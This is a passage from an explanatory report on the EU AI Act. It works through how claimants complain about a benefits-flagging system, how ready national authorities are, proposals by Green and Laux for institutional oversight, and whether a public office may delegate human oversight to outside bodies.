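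This means an equality body doesn't need to work out which company holds which document, but it also makes the equality body dependent on another authority. In June 2026, all 27 member states had named their rights bodies, but six had not yet designated any authority that those bodies could send a request to.

### One complaint, from arrival to remedy

Suppose the flagging system went on the market in January 2028, so all the high-risk duties apply. In March the office stops a woman's payment because the system has matched her with someone else's earnings. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think an organisation has breached the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The dates below are invented, assuming a fairly quick investigation.

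| 2028 | What happens to the claimant | What the authority knows or does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Her payment stops | It has the results of the office's rights assessment, but knows nothing of her case |
| 20 March | She appeals and asks the office for an explanation | Still nothing |
| 20 April | She complains to the authority | It reads her account and the office's letter |
| 12 June | She wins her appeal, and the office pays the arrears | It requests the log, the case record and the staff instructions |
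| 15 September | No change | It finds that the system matches people by name without checking dates of birth, and that officials have four minutes for each file |
| 1 December | No change | It orders the provider to correct the matching and the office to give officials more time |
| 22 December | No change | The 15 working days end |

The claimant gets her money back through the appeal. The authority can have a system corrected, withdrawn or recalled, but it cannot decide whether she is entitled to benefits or replace the office's decision. Its findings could still help her in court if the appeal failed. They could also help the other people the system matched wrongly, but only if the office rechecks their files or they learn of the fault in time to appeal. The Act does not expressly require the office to reopen old decisions when it corrects the system.

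The delay affects many other people too. If officials miss 20% of wrong flags, as in the failed test described earlier, the office stops about 310 payments by mistake between 1 March and 22 December. If one in a hundred of the people affected complained to the authority, it would receive about three complaints. It could easily treat them as isolated errors unless it asked for figures on all the flags.

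Evidence can also be lost if an authority waits too long to ask for it. An office that keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum could delete the March entry in September. The authority in this example asked in June, but if it had asked in October, it might have found only the official's note that she had "confirmed an irregularity".

Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work but sets no deadline for a reply. Data protection law gives a waiting claimant a stronger position, because she can go to court if the data protection authority does not tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months. A claimant who believes that no person really decided her case should therefore consider a complaint under the GDPR as well.

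In late 2026, the GDPR is also the more useful route because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Commission has opened an online tool for Article 85 complaints, but it covers only systems the AI Office supervises, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A complaint about a city's use of its benefits system belongs with the national authority, if there is one.

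### How many authorities are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate an authority.

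According to the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 overview, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI systems. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six, including Austria and Belgium, had designated neither.

CMS's figure of about 2,000 market surveillance authorities includes the existing regulators of products such as toys, lifts and fertilisers, which will deal with AI inside those products. Greece's recycling agency, for example, is included in the figure but will not inspect benefits offices.

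National arrangements differ widely. Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies, and a Dutch draft law from April 2026 proposes ten. Spain has had a specialised agency, AESIA, since 2023. According to CMS, a draft law would make AESIA responsible for the first five headings of Annex III, which include public benefits. The German government wants the Federal Network Agency to do most of the work, but in June 2026 both chambers of parliament still had to pass the necessary law.

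Denmark shows why designating authorities may not be enough to give people a place to complain. The Future of Life Institute lists the country as having designated all its authorities, under a law in force since August 2025 that names the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration. But a year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The 2025 law may not cover all the rules that began to apply in August 2026, which would explain the difference.

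The Act requires authorities to have adequate staff, money and technical resources, but the Future of Life Institute's overview does not record how many people they employ. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its new powers began in August 2026. That unit deals with the most advanced models, not with benefits offices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resources of its enforcement.

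With limited staff, a national authority might investigate each public body only rarely. Suppose it has ten inspectors who each work 200 days a year, and a thorough investigation takes one inspector 60 days. The authority can complete about 33 investigations a year. If the country has 300 municipalities with one high-risk system each, the authority will reach each municipality about once every nine years, even if it does nothing else.

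### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If outside supervision is slow and thinly spread, claimants depend mainly on the official who reviews the flag. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that lawmakers have put too much faith in these officials. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or adopted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on controversial risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare.

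Green found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions taken solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green thinks all three fail. An agency can escape the first by adding a person who approves everything. The second assumes that people use their discretion to correct errors, and the third does not define "meaningful" precisely.

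His main claims are that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable. He bases the first claim on experiments and field studies of how people respond to automated advice. The second is that politicians and the public stop asking whether an agency should use a system at all, because a person seems to be checking it.

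Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change a sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's doubts about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

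Oversight can also move blame down to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him with a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the technology companies more responsible than the officers because the chief and the companies chose to introduce the system.

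Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule. Green himself mentions the child welfare staff in Allegheny County who overrode many faulty scores, and the reviewers of airline passenger data rejected most of the matches they received. The Polish job centres and the Spanish police fit his argument much better. But his practical conclusion does not depend on it being a general rule. If oversight works in some offices and fails in others, an agency should have to show that it works in its own offices.

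Green also argues that policymakers should improve or stop using an algorithm they do not trust without many overrides. This argument, like the EDPS's similar advice, is more convincing when a flag is a recommendation to stop someone's payment than when it only marks a file for an official to open.

### Written justification, then approval

Green wants to replace the general requirement for human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which takes place in two stages before an agency may use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency must justify its plan in writing, starting with whether it should use an algorithm for the decision at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

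People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is good, the algorithm can do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. At the benefits office, comparing two income figures needs little discretion, but judging whether a hospital stay excuses a missed deadline needs a lot.

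The agency must then provide evidence that people and the algorithm work well together. Green proposes starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the system. The agency should adopt it only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve and that officials can carry out the oversight expected of them. The report must also explain how the agency will monitor oversight once the system is in use.

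In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether the system may go ahead. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report to the council on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before it votes. State and federal agencies could adapt the US procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and explains its response. Courts can review whether the agency took the comments seriously.

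The AI Act requires less than Green's proposal, because the benefits office's rights assessment does not have to prove that the oversight works, and nobody has to approve the assessment. Under Green's proposal, the city council would learn before voting on the system that officials had missed 12 of the 60 wrong flags in the test. If councillors approved the system anyway, they would have to answer for that decision, and the city could not so easily blame an official for the next wrongful suspension.

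### Designing oversight around distrust

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute agrees that institutions should compensate for the weaknesses of individual overseers, but he would not concentrate the safeguards at the point of adoption. His paper *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. For example, voters can trust a government more easily when it has to face elections and courts.

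Laux distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made, such as the official who reviews a flag, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. People in either group may lack the necessary skills or have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes six principles to guard against this, which the benefits office could apply as follows.

| Principle | Application to the benefits office |
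|---|---|
| Justification | Show that officials and auditors are competent, with test results where possible |
| Periodical mandates | Change the external auditor every few years, so that it has less reason to please the office |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide difficult cases, so that one person's bias or bad motives matter less |
| Limited powers for each institution | Do not let one body run the system, audit it and hear the appeals |
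| Justiciability and accountability | Make sure that claimants can appeal, complain and go to court |
| Transparency | Publish how review works and how well officials perform, in language that claimants understand |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years takes knowledge that the next auditor has to acquire. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, and Laux considers two people almost always too few to gain much from combining judgments. He would add a third person to the AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches if its aim were better judgment.

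Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but argues that a test needs an agreed standard of success, which is easier to find for deaths and injuries than for fairness. An agency might publish a precise figure for "fairness" and create an illusion of certainty about a question on which people reasonably disagree. This problem is serious if the council wants proof that the system treats every group fairly, but less so for wrongful suspensions, because the office can usually establish who was entitled to a payment.

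In 2023, Laux thought that reading a duty to test human oversight into the draft AI Act would go too far. Two years later, he and Ruschemeier read a limited version of that duty into the final Act, for measures against automation bias. On that reading, the law already includes part of what Green wants, but not the public vote.

### How both proposals stand up to objections

Small public bodies may be unable to carry out either proposal. A town of 10,000 people cannot run a series of psychology experiments, and its councillors may not understand the results. Green answers in part that his procedure would apply only above a certain level of risk, and that developers could carry out many of the tests. Towns that buy the same system could share the laboratory results, but each would still have to test its own officials, since their workload and managers differ. Even a small office could run the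 seeded test described earlier. Laux's proposal is harder to staff because it needs several outside institutions with similar technical skills to check one another, and many states have not yet set up even one. A city could begin with the principles that need no new institution, such as publishing test results and changing auditors.

Approval before use also causes delay. Under the earlier assumptions, six months without the system would leave about 250 more ineligible claims undetected at the benefits office, but would also avoid about 960 wrong flags. Whether the delay does harm therefore depends on the system, and nobody can tell until it has been tested. Green adds that an agency can still improve its work in other ways without an algorithm. Software updates after approval are a greater difficulty, because the office might put off correcting known faults if every update needed a new vote.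 The council could instead require a new vote for changes to the system's purpose, its threshold or the effect of a flag, and let the office make urgent corrections and report them afterwards.

Political capture is a more serious weakness in Green's plan. Benefits claimants are a minority, and a council majority elected on a promise to cut fraud might see a system's harshness as a reason to approve it. The provider may also have more time and money than claimants to influence the vote. Green acknowledges that real public participation remains an open challenge, and that successful bans on police facial recognition in US cities took determined local campaigns. Councils could not approve the uses he would ban outright, but those probably would not include a flagging system for benefits.

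Laux's principles offer better protection here because they do not depend on a single vote. A claimant can go to court even if most voters like the system. Poland's experience supports him. A Constitutional Court ruling, rather than resistance from job centre staff, led Poland to stop profiling jobseekers, though only after several years.

Some errors appear only when a system is in use. The tax office may change its data format, or officials who were careful during the test may become less so after 2,000 files. In Kentucky, judges' response to risk scores changed within a few years. Green would therefore require agencies to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, for example by comparing override rates between racial groups. Laux relies on audits and appeals, which deal with systems already in operation. Monitoring, audits and appeals can all reveal a new fault, but usually after it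 has affected someone. Under either proposal, the benefits office would still need a capable reviewer to check the file before the payment stops, to prevent the first wrongful suspension.

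## Whether a public body can delegate its oversight to an authority

The benefits office has too few capable reviewers, so its manager would like to delegate human oversight to the market surveillance authority. The AI Act does not expressly forbid this, but it gives the authority a different job, and national law usually limits how far a public body can delegate its powers. The office can still get a good deal of outside help, so the manager needs to know which oversight tasks it can delegate.

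### Who checks, who decides and who answers

The manager's plan raises three separate questions: who does the checking, who has the power to change the decision, and who is legally responsible for it. Suppose a specialist in a neighbouring city reads the office's flagged files, finds that a tax record in a claimant's file belongs to someone else, and emails the office. She has done the checking, but if nobody acts on her email, the claimant's payment still stops. If the claimant goes to court, the case is against the city named on the decision letter.

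Hospitals divide work in the same way. An outside laboratory examines a tissue sample, a surgeon decides whether to operate, and the hospital answers to the patient. This works as long as the surgeon reads the laboratory's report before deciding.

Splitting the work has a drawback in the benefits office too, because Sterz and colleagues and the EU data protection authorities expect a reviewer to have both knowledge and the power to change the decision. If the office delegates only the checking, it still needs an official who considers the result and can act on it. To delegate the power as well, it needs a law that allows this.

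### What the AI Act allows outsiders to do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A contract that names only an institution would therefore not be enough. The deployer has to know which people will do the work and make sure each of them has all four.

Those people do not have to be employed by the office. The Act defines a deployer as a body that uses a system "under its authority", and its rule on AI literacy covers both the deployer's staff and others who operate a system on the deployer's behalf. Both provisions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. According to the preamble, the people who confirm a biometric match may also come from more than one entity.

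Article 26(3) does not itself permit a public body to outsource its oversight. It leaves deployers free to organise their "own resources and activities" when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, but it gives a public body no power that national law withholds, and the deployer's other legal duties still apply. The authority's inspectors are also hardly the city's own resources, since the city cannot set their hours or priorities.

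Providers can appoint an authorised representative to perform their duties under a written mandate. The Act has no matching role for deployers, which suggests that legislators did not expect deployers to transfer their duties. This argument is only moderately strong because the Act's provision on scope mentions representatives for providers outside the EU. Authorities might struggle to reach those providers without a representative, but they can easily reach a city in the EU. Still, no article in the Act lets a city transfer its legal duties.

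The rest of Article 26 is written as if the deployer and the authority are different bodies. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the authority, and it must cooperate when the authority takes action. Suppose an inspector from the authority oversaw the flags and noticed that many were wrong. She would have to notify her own employer on the city's behalf, and her colleagues would then investigate whether she had noticed soon enough.

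This argument rests on the Act's structure and does not amount to a prohibition. The Act accepts self-supervision in one case. The EDPS is the competent authority for EU institutions and bodies and is itself an EU body, so it would have to supervise its own use of a high-risk system. But that overlap would arise only from the EDPS's own work, whereas a city and an authority that signed an oversight agreement would create one by choice.

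### An authority that reviews its own work

Competent authorities must be impartial, and under the European Commission's *Article 70* their members must refrain from any action incompatible with their duties. Suppose an authority's inspector confirms a flag based on someone else's earnings, and the city stops the claimant's payment. If the claimant complains to the authority, it has to judge whether its own inspector did the job properly, and perhaps give orders to a city that followed her advice.

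The authority could put its reviewers and investigators in separate departments, so that nobody investigates their own decision. But both departments would share a head, a budget and a reputation, and a finding that the oversight had failed would reflect badly on the whole authority.

It is unclear whether separate departments would satisfy the law. The Act is much more explicit about notifying authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, a notifying authority must avoid conflicts of interest with the certification organisations it approves. It may not offer any activity they perform, or any consultancy on a commercial or competitive basis.

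Article 70 contains no such ban for market surveillance authorities, but the general duty of impartiality should probably be read as covering the problem. An authority that does a deployer's work and then inspects it has the same kind of conflict that Article 28 is meant to prevent. A defender of delegation could still argue that the omission was deliberate.

Delegation could leave a claimant without an impartial body to complain to under either the AI Act or the GDPR. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that states were relying on existing institutions for market surveillance, and that several had given the role to their data protection authorities. Such an authority would also hear a GDPR complaint that no person had really decided the claimant's case. If its own staff had reviewed the flag, it would be judging their work in both roles.

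The conflict is greater in policing, migration and justice, where the supervising authority must be free from outside instructions. A police force that assigned oversight to the authority would have to tell it what to check and by when. If the force gave no instructions, it could hardly claim to have organised the oversight.

The authority can still help, because Article 70 lets it give guidance and advice on implementing the Act. It could explain to the benefits office what an overseer should know about the system, or comment on the design of a seeded test, but the office would still handle the flags itself.

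### When an outside body must give permission

The Act does give an outside body a binding decision in one field, remote biometric identification by the police. Police may not use it live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and Article 5(3) requires the outside body's permission for each use. Article 26(10) applies a similar rule when police use it on recordings in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime.

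| | Live identification in public places, Article 5(3) | Identification from recordings, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority | A judicial authority, or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| When police must ask | Before use or, in urgent cases, within 24 hours | Before use, or without undue delay and within 48 hours |
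| When police need no permission | Never | When they first identify a possible suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |
| If the answer is no | They stop at once and delete all data and results | They stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use |

Suppose police want to search a month of station recordings for a man suspected of robbery. A judge considers whether the search is necessary and its scope narrow enough, and gives permission. The software then finds a possible match, which the judge never sees. Two officers separately check whether the face is the suspect's, unless the law exempts them from the two-person check. The police may not arrest him based on the software's result alone.

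The judge decides whether the police may use the system, but the officers oversee its output. So even where the Act expressly involves an outside body, the police still have to organise human oversight themselves.

The permission must also be specific. The recital behind Article 5(3), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, calls for an "express and specific authorisation", in principle before use. A judge's approval of all of a police force's live searches for the coming year would not meet that standard.

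Lawyers often argue that if legislators grant something expressly in one place, they withhold it elsewhere. Here, the legislators gave an outside body a binding decision in another context, with deadlines and consequences for a refusal, but wrote nothing similar for benefits. An office therefore cannot claim that the Act already gives the market surveillance authority this role. The argument does not rule out a national parliament creating such a role. A country might, for example, require a judge's permission before any office stops a benefit because of an automated flag, though the office would still need its own overseers.

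The word "independent" appears in Article 5(3) but not in Article 26(10). A country that relied on that omission to let an administrative body with ties to the police approve searches of recordings would be taking a legal risk. In *Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), a 2021 case about access to phone records, the Court of Justice held that whoever approves the access must be a third party to the investigation, which excludes a prosecutor who directs it. The Court was interpreting a different law, but its reasoning applies just as well to an authority that approves, performs or reviews work in which it has a stake.

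Separately, the Act requires police to notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each live search, and to report to both every year on searches of recordings.

### When a public body may pass on its powers

The AI Act does not settle who may exercise a city's power to stop a benefit. Mir (2024) explains in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* that the Act regulates AI mainly as a potentially dangerous product. It leaves open many questions that matter to public bodies, such as what legal basis they need for automated decisions. National law has to answer them, and it usually starts from the rule that a body with a statutory power must exercise that power itself unless the law allows otherwise.

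Spain's *Ley 40/2015, de 1 de octubre* (2015), the general law on how public bodies are organised, sets detailed rules for delegation. Under Article 8, a public body cannot renounce its powers. Article 9 lets it delegate the exercise of those powers to another body in the same administration, or to a public entity attached to that administration. The delegate must state in each decision that it is acting by delegation, and the decision legally counts as the delegating body's own. The delegating body must publish the delegation and can revoke it at any time. The delegate cannot pass the power on unless a statute expressly allows it.

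A Spanish city could therefore use Article 9 to delegate decisions on suspensions to another of its departments, but not to AESIA, which belongs to the national administration.

Article 11 is more promising because it applies between administrations. A body that lacks the technical means for a task, or could have it done more efficiently elsewhere, can entrust "material or technical" activities to another public body. The activities must already be among the other body's tasks, and if the two bodies belong to different administrations, those administrations must sign and publish an agreement. The entrusting body keeps the power and the substance of its exercise, and must still issue any legal decision itself.

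AESIA could at most compare the date of birth on a tax record with the one on a claim, which is a technical activity, and only if such work were among its tasks. It could not judge whether a hospital stay excuses a missed deadline, because that belongs to the substance of the decision. Under Article 11, AESIA would also become a data processor, handling personal data for the city and on its instructions. This would be an odd role for AESIA because it supervises the city.

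Article 41 of the same law, published in Spain's official gazette, covers automated decisions (BOE, 2023). Before making such decisions, a public body must name who is responsible for the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, if necessary, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body that answers if someone challenges the decision. Several bodies can therefore look after one system, and the claimant still knows which one to sue.

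The rule is narrow, however. Spain's finance ministry, the Ministerio de Hacienda, describes automated action as action a public body carries out entirely by electronic means, with no public employee directly involved. Article 41 would apply if software suspended payments on its own, but not if an official reviewed each case it flagged. The "supervision" mentioned in Article 41 is part of running the system, not oversight by the market surveillance authority. A city that Article 41 does not cover could still copy the method and write down who does what.

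Italy puts more weight on the individual. Article 14 of its Law 132/2025 allows public administrations to use AI to support their decisions. The person who decides keeps their autonomy and power to decide, and alone remains responsible for the decision and the procedure. The article does not deal with delegation to another body, but an Italian city could hardly argue that sending the files to an outside authority also transferred its official's responsibility.

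EU institutions face their own limit on delegation, the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion, because that would replace the institution's choices with the delegate's and in effect transfer responsibility.

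The Court has since become more flexible. In 2014 it accepted that ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, could ban short selling in some situations, because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions. The doctrine does not bind a city acting under national law, but an EU agency that wanted another body to oversee its high-risk system would have to take it into account. Its reasoning also carries over to the benefits office. The city can check whether an outside body has correctly applied the city's criteria. But if that body decides what counts as a good excuse, the city loses control of a decision it must still answer for.

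### The case for a central team

The manager has good reasons to want help. Mir notes that public authorities fall well short in the competence and training that overseers need. Constantino (2022) argued in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal* that the draft of Article 14 paid little attention to overseers' responsibilities and might not succeed in front-line services such as police departments. Legislators have since changed the text, but an official who spends her day with claimants still has little time to study how a model works.

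A central team can also spot patterns that a single town might miss. If the tax office changes its data format, one small town may get three strange flags and dismiss them. A team that receives flags from 20 towns would see 60 and investigate. It could also notice that two towns treat the same kind of claim differently.

Distance from the caseload also helps, because the team would not face a queue of claimants or a local savings target. A reviewer employed elsewhere would have had less to fear from the managers of Poland's job centres.

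These are strong arguments for a central team, but not for placing it in the market surveillance authority. Article 70 requires the authority's staff to understand, between them, AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product standards, but not benefits law. An inspector might be able to explain why the system produced a score of 80 without knowing whether a student grant counts as income.

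The inspector would also lack the kind of knowledge that helped child welfare staff in Allegheny County resist faulty scores. She could phone the claimant from the capital, but a local official may already know that the town's largest employer pays wages a month late.

The authority would soon come under pressure too, because it would have its own queue of files to review. The authority described earlier has ten inspectors and can complete about 33 investigations a year. If 300 small municipalities each sent it 38 flags a year, it would have 11,400 flags to review. At 30 minutes each, that is 5,700 hours, or more than three and a half full-time posts. The authority could then complete only about 21 investigations a year, and every larger city that joined would reduce the number further. Claimants would gain a reviewer, but the only body that can order the provider to correct the system would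 have less time to investigate.

### Five arrangements compared

The office has other places to look for overseers. The table assumes that each has competent staff.

| Who oversees | Power to override | Access to the file | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Full, if her job description grants it | Full, and she can phone the claimant | Same day | Low, because she shares the office's workload and targets | Clear: the city decides and answers |
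| Internal unit | Full, if the city's rules grant it | Full | A day or two | Moderate: same employer, different manager | Clear |
| Shared public unit | Often only a recommendation; a binding decision needs a basis in national law | Whatever the agreement and data protection law allow | Days, so the agreement needs a deadline | Fairly high, though the municipalities pay for it | The municipality answers, but needs clear written terms |
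| Supplier | None that it should use on claims; it can correct or switch off the software | Limited by contract and data protection law | Fast for technical faults | Low, because it would be judging its own product | Weak: it owes its duties to the city, not to the claimant |
| Competent authority | None over individual claims; it can order corrections or a recall | Full, in an investigation | Weeks or months | High, until it takes on the office's work | Confused: it might have to investigate itself |

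No option in the table is good on every criterion. A caseworker is the quickest and knows the most about the claimant, but she is the most exposed to pressure from her manager. The internal unit is less exposed to that pressure and nearly as good on the other criteria. For a city with 20,000 claims, it therefore makes sense for caseworkers to decide on flags and for an internal unit without a savings target to review proposed suspensions, monitor patterns and have the power to stop the system.

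The supplier would have a conflict of interest as overseer, even though it knows the software best. Its staff would have to report that three-quarters of the flags are wrong, while their employer wants to sell the same system to the next city. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, made a related point about the Commission's proposal, warning against too much trust in providers to supply the infrastructure for oversight. The office should not let the supplier decide whether the matching of names has been fixed, even though it needs the supplier to make the repair.

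A city that commissions a custom system has even less reason to expect the supplier to take responsibility for it because, as Mir points out, the city, rather than the contractor, is then the provider. A city that buys a finished product can also become the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

### A municipality with 300 claims a year

A small municipality cannot set up an internal unit for a system it hardly uses. Suppose it receives 300 claims a year and uses the same software as the benefits office, with the same base rate and accuracy. About 12 claims are ineligible, and the system flags nine of them. It also flags about 29 of the 288 eligible claims, for a total of 38 flags a year.

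Reviewing the flags takes 19 hours a year, at 30 minutes each. The municipality therefore has enough time for oversight, but its official gets very little practice because she sees a wrong flag only about once a fortnight. A seeded test with 80 files would take her 40 hours and contain as many flags as she normally handles in two years.

She also cannot tell whether a rise in flags comes from a fault or from chance. The municipality gets about three flags in an average month. If flags arrive independently, it will get six or more by chance in about one month in ten. An instruction to stop the system whenever flags reach double the monthly average would produce roughly one false alarm a year.

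Before it looks for help, the municipality should ask whether it needs the system. An official could read all 300 claims in 150 hours, about a tenth of a full-time post, and might find all 12 ineligible claims, including the three that the system misses. The system saves her at most 131 hours a year. The municipality also has to pay for the software and spend time on the rights assessment, registration, training, log-keeping and tests, which may cancel out the saving for many municipalities of this size.

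If the municipality keeps the system, a shared unit is the most useful source of help. If 20 such municipalities set one up, they would together have 6,000 claims and about 760 flags a year, or 63 flags a month. At that volume, a sudden doubling in monthly flags would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The unit could prepare one set of seeded cases for all of them, compare flags across groups of claimants, and negotiate with the provider on behalf of 20 customers.

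Each municipality's own official would still review the flags, speak to the claimants and make the decisions. The unit could act as a second reviewer when the official proposes to suspend a payment. If the official catches 80% of wrong flags and confirms all the correct ones, she proposes about 15 suspensions a year, six of them mistaken. The unit would need 150 hours a year to review the 300 proposals from 20 municipalities. If it also caught 80% of the mistakes, independently of the official, each municipality would make about one wrongful suspension a year instead of six.

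The unit's opinion could be binding or only advisory. A binding opinion would protect claimants better, but in Spain it might go beyond the technical tasks that Article 11 allows. To avoid this risk, a municipality could keep the final decision and promise in writing that payment continues until its official has read the unit's opinion. If she disagrees, she records why. The promise is worth little if she never reads the opinions, so the unit should report each year how often she followed them and what happened when she did not.

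### What the mandate to a shared unit must state

Spanish law lists what an agreement between public bodies must contain, including the parties' powers, each side's tasks, the costs, a procedure for monitoring the agreement, the consequences of a breach, and a term of normally no more than four years. The list does not formally apply to entrustments under Article 11, which have shorter requirements, but it is a good model for municipalities in any country. Together with the duties in Article 26, it suggests the following contents for a mandate:

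- **Legal basis:** the law that gives the municipality its power over benefits, and the law that allows the unit to help.
- **Tasks:** what the unit does, such as second reviews and monthly comparisons, and what it may not do, such as stopping a payment.
- **People:** the named individuals or posts that carry out oversight, with their training, and who replaces them when they are ill.
- **Effect of an opinion:** whether it binds the municipality, and who decides if the two disagree.
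- **Power to stop the system:** who can use it, for which municipalities, and who can restart the system.
- **Access:** which parts of a claimant's file the unit can open, for how long, and its role under data protection law.
- **Deadlines:** how quickly the unit replies, with payment continuing in the meantime.
- **Records:** who keeps the logs, opinions and reasons, and how a claimant, court or authority obtains them.
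- **Reports:** who tells the provider and the market surveillance authority about risks and serious incidents.
- **Responsibility:** a statement that the municipality issues the decision, explains it and defends it on appeal.
- **Changes and ending:** whether the unit may pass work to anyone else, how the parties test its performance, and how the municipality takes the work back.

The municipality should also settle who is the provider and who is the deployer. If the unit has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, the unit is probably the provider, and the municipalities that use the system are deployers. If the unit also runs the system and decides which claims go through it, the unit may be a deployer too. The agreement can record what the parties intend, but an authority or court will look at who controls the use in practice.

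A clause that makes the unit pay for its mistakes can be useful because it settles which of the two bodies bears the cost. But a claimant who lost her payment can still hold the municipality to account for its decision.

### What no court or guideline has settled

No court has ruled on who may carry out a deployer's oversight under Article 26, and the Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification. Its guidelines on deployers' duties were planned for 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Several points remain open:

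- **Whether overseers may work for another public body.** The wording of Article 26(2) suggests that they may, provided the deployer can really assign them the task and meets the other conditions.
- **Whether a market surveillance authority may do the work if it separates its departments.** Article 70 suggests that it may not, but does not contain an express ban.
- **How much power an outside overseer needs.** Article 26(2) requires "authority", and Article 14 describes people who can override an output. A reviewer who only gives advice may fall short, even if the office almost always follows it.
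- **Whether two people can add up to one human decision.** Suppose a specialist in the shared unit examines the file but cannot change the outcome, and an official who can change it signs without looking. Each has half of what the data protection authorities expect of a reviewer. A court might accept the combination or treat the decision as solely automated.
- **Whether several bodies can be deployers of one system.** The Act's definition does not rule it out, but the Act has no rules on how they would divide their duties.

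The last two points matter most to small municipalities, because a shared unit raises both. A municipality can reduce the risk by having the official who signs also read the evidence, which would take a few hours a year at about 15 proposed suspensions. It can also ask the market surveillance authority for written advice before it signs the agreement, while the terms are still easy to change. The advice would not bind a court, but it would show how the authority interprets the Act.
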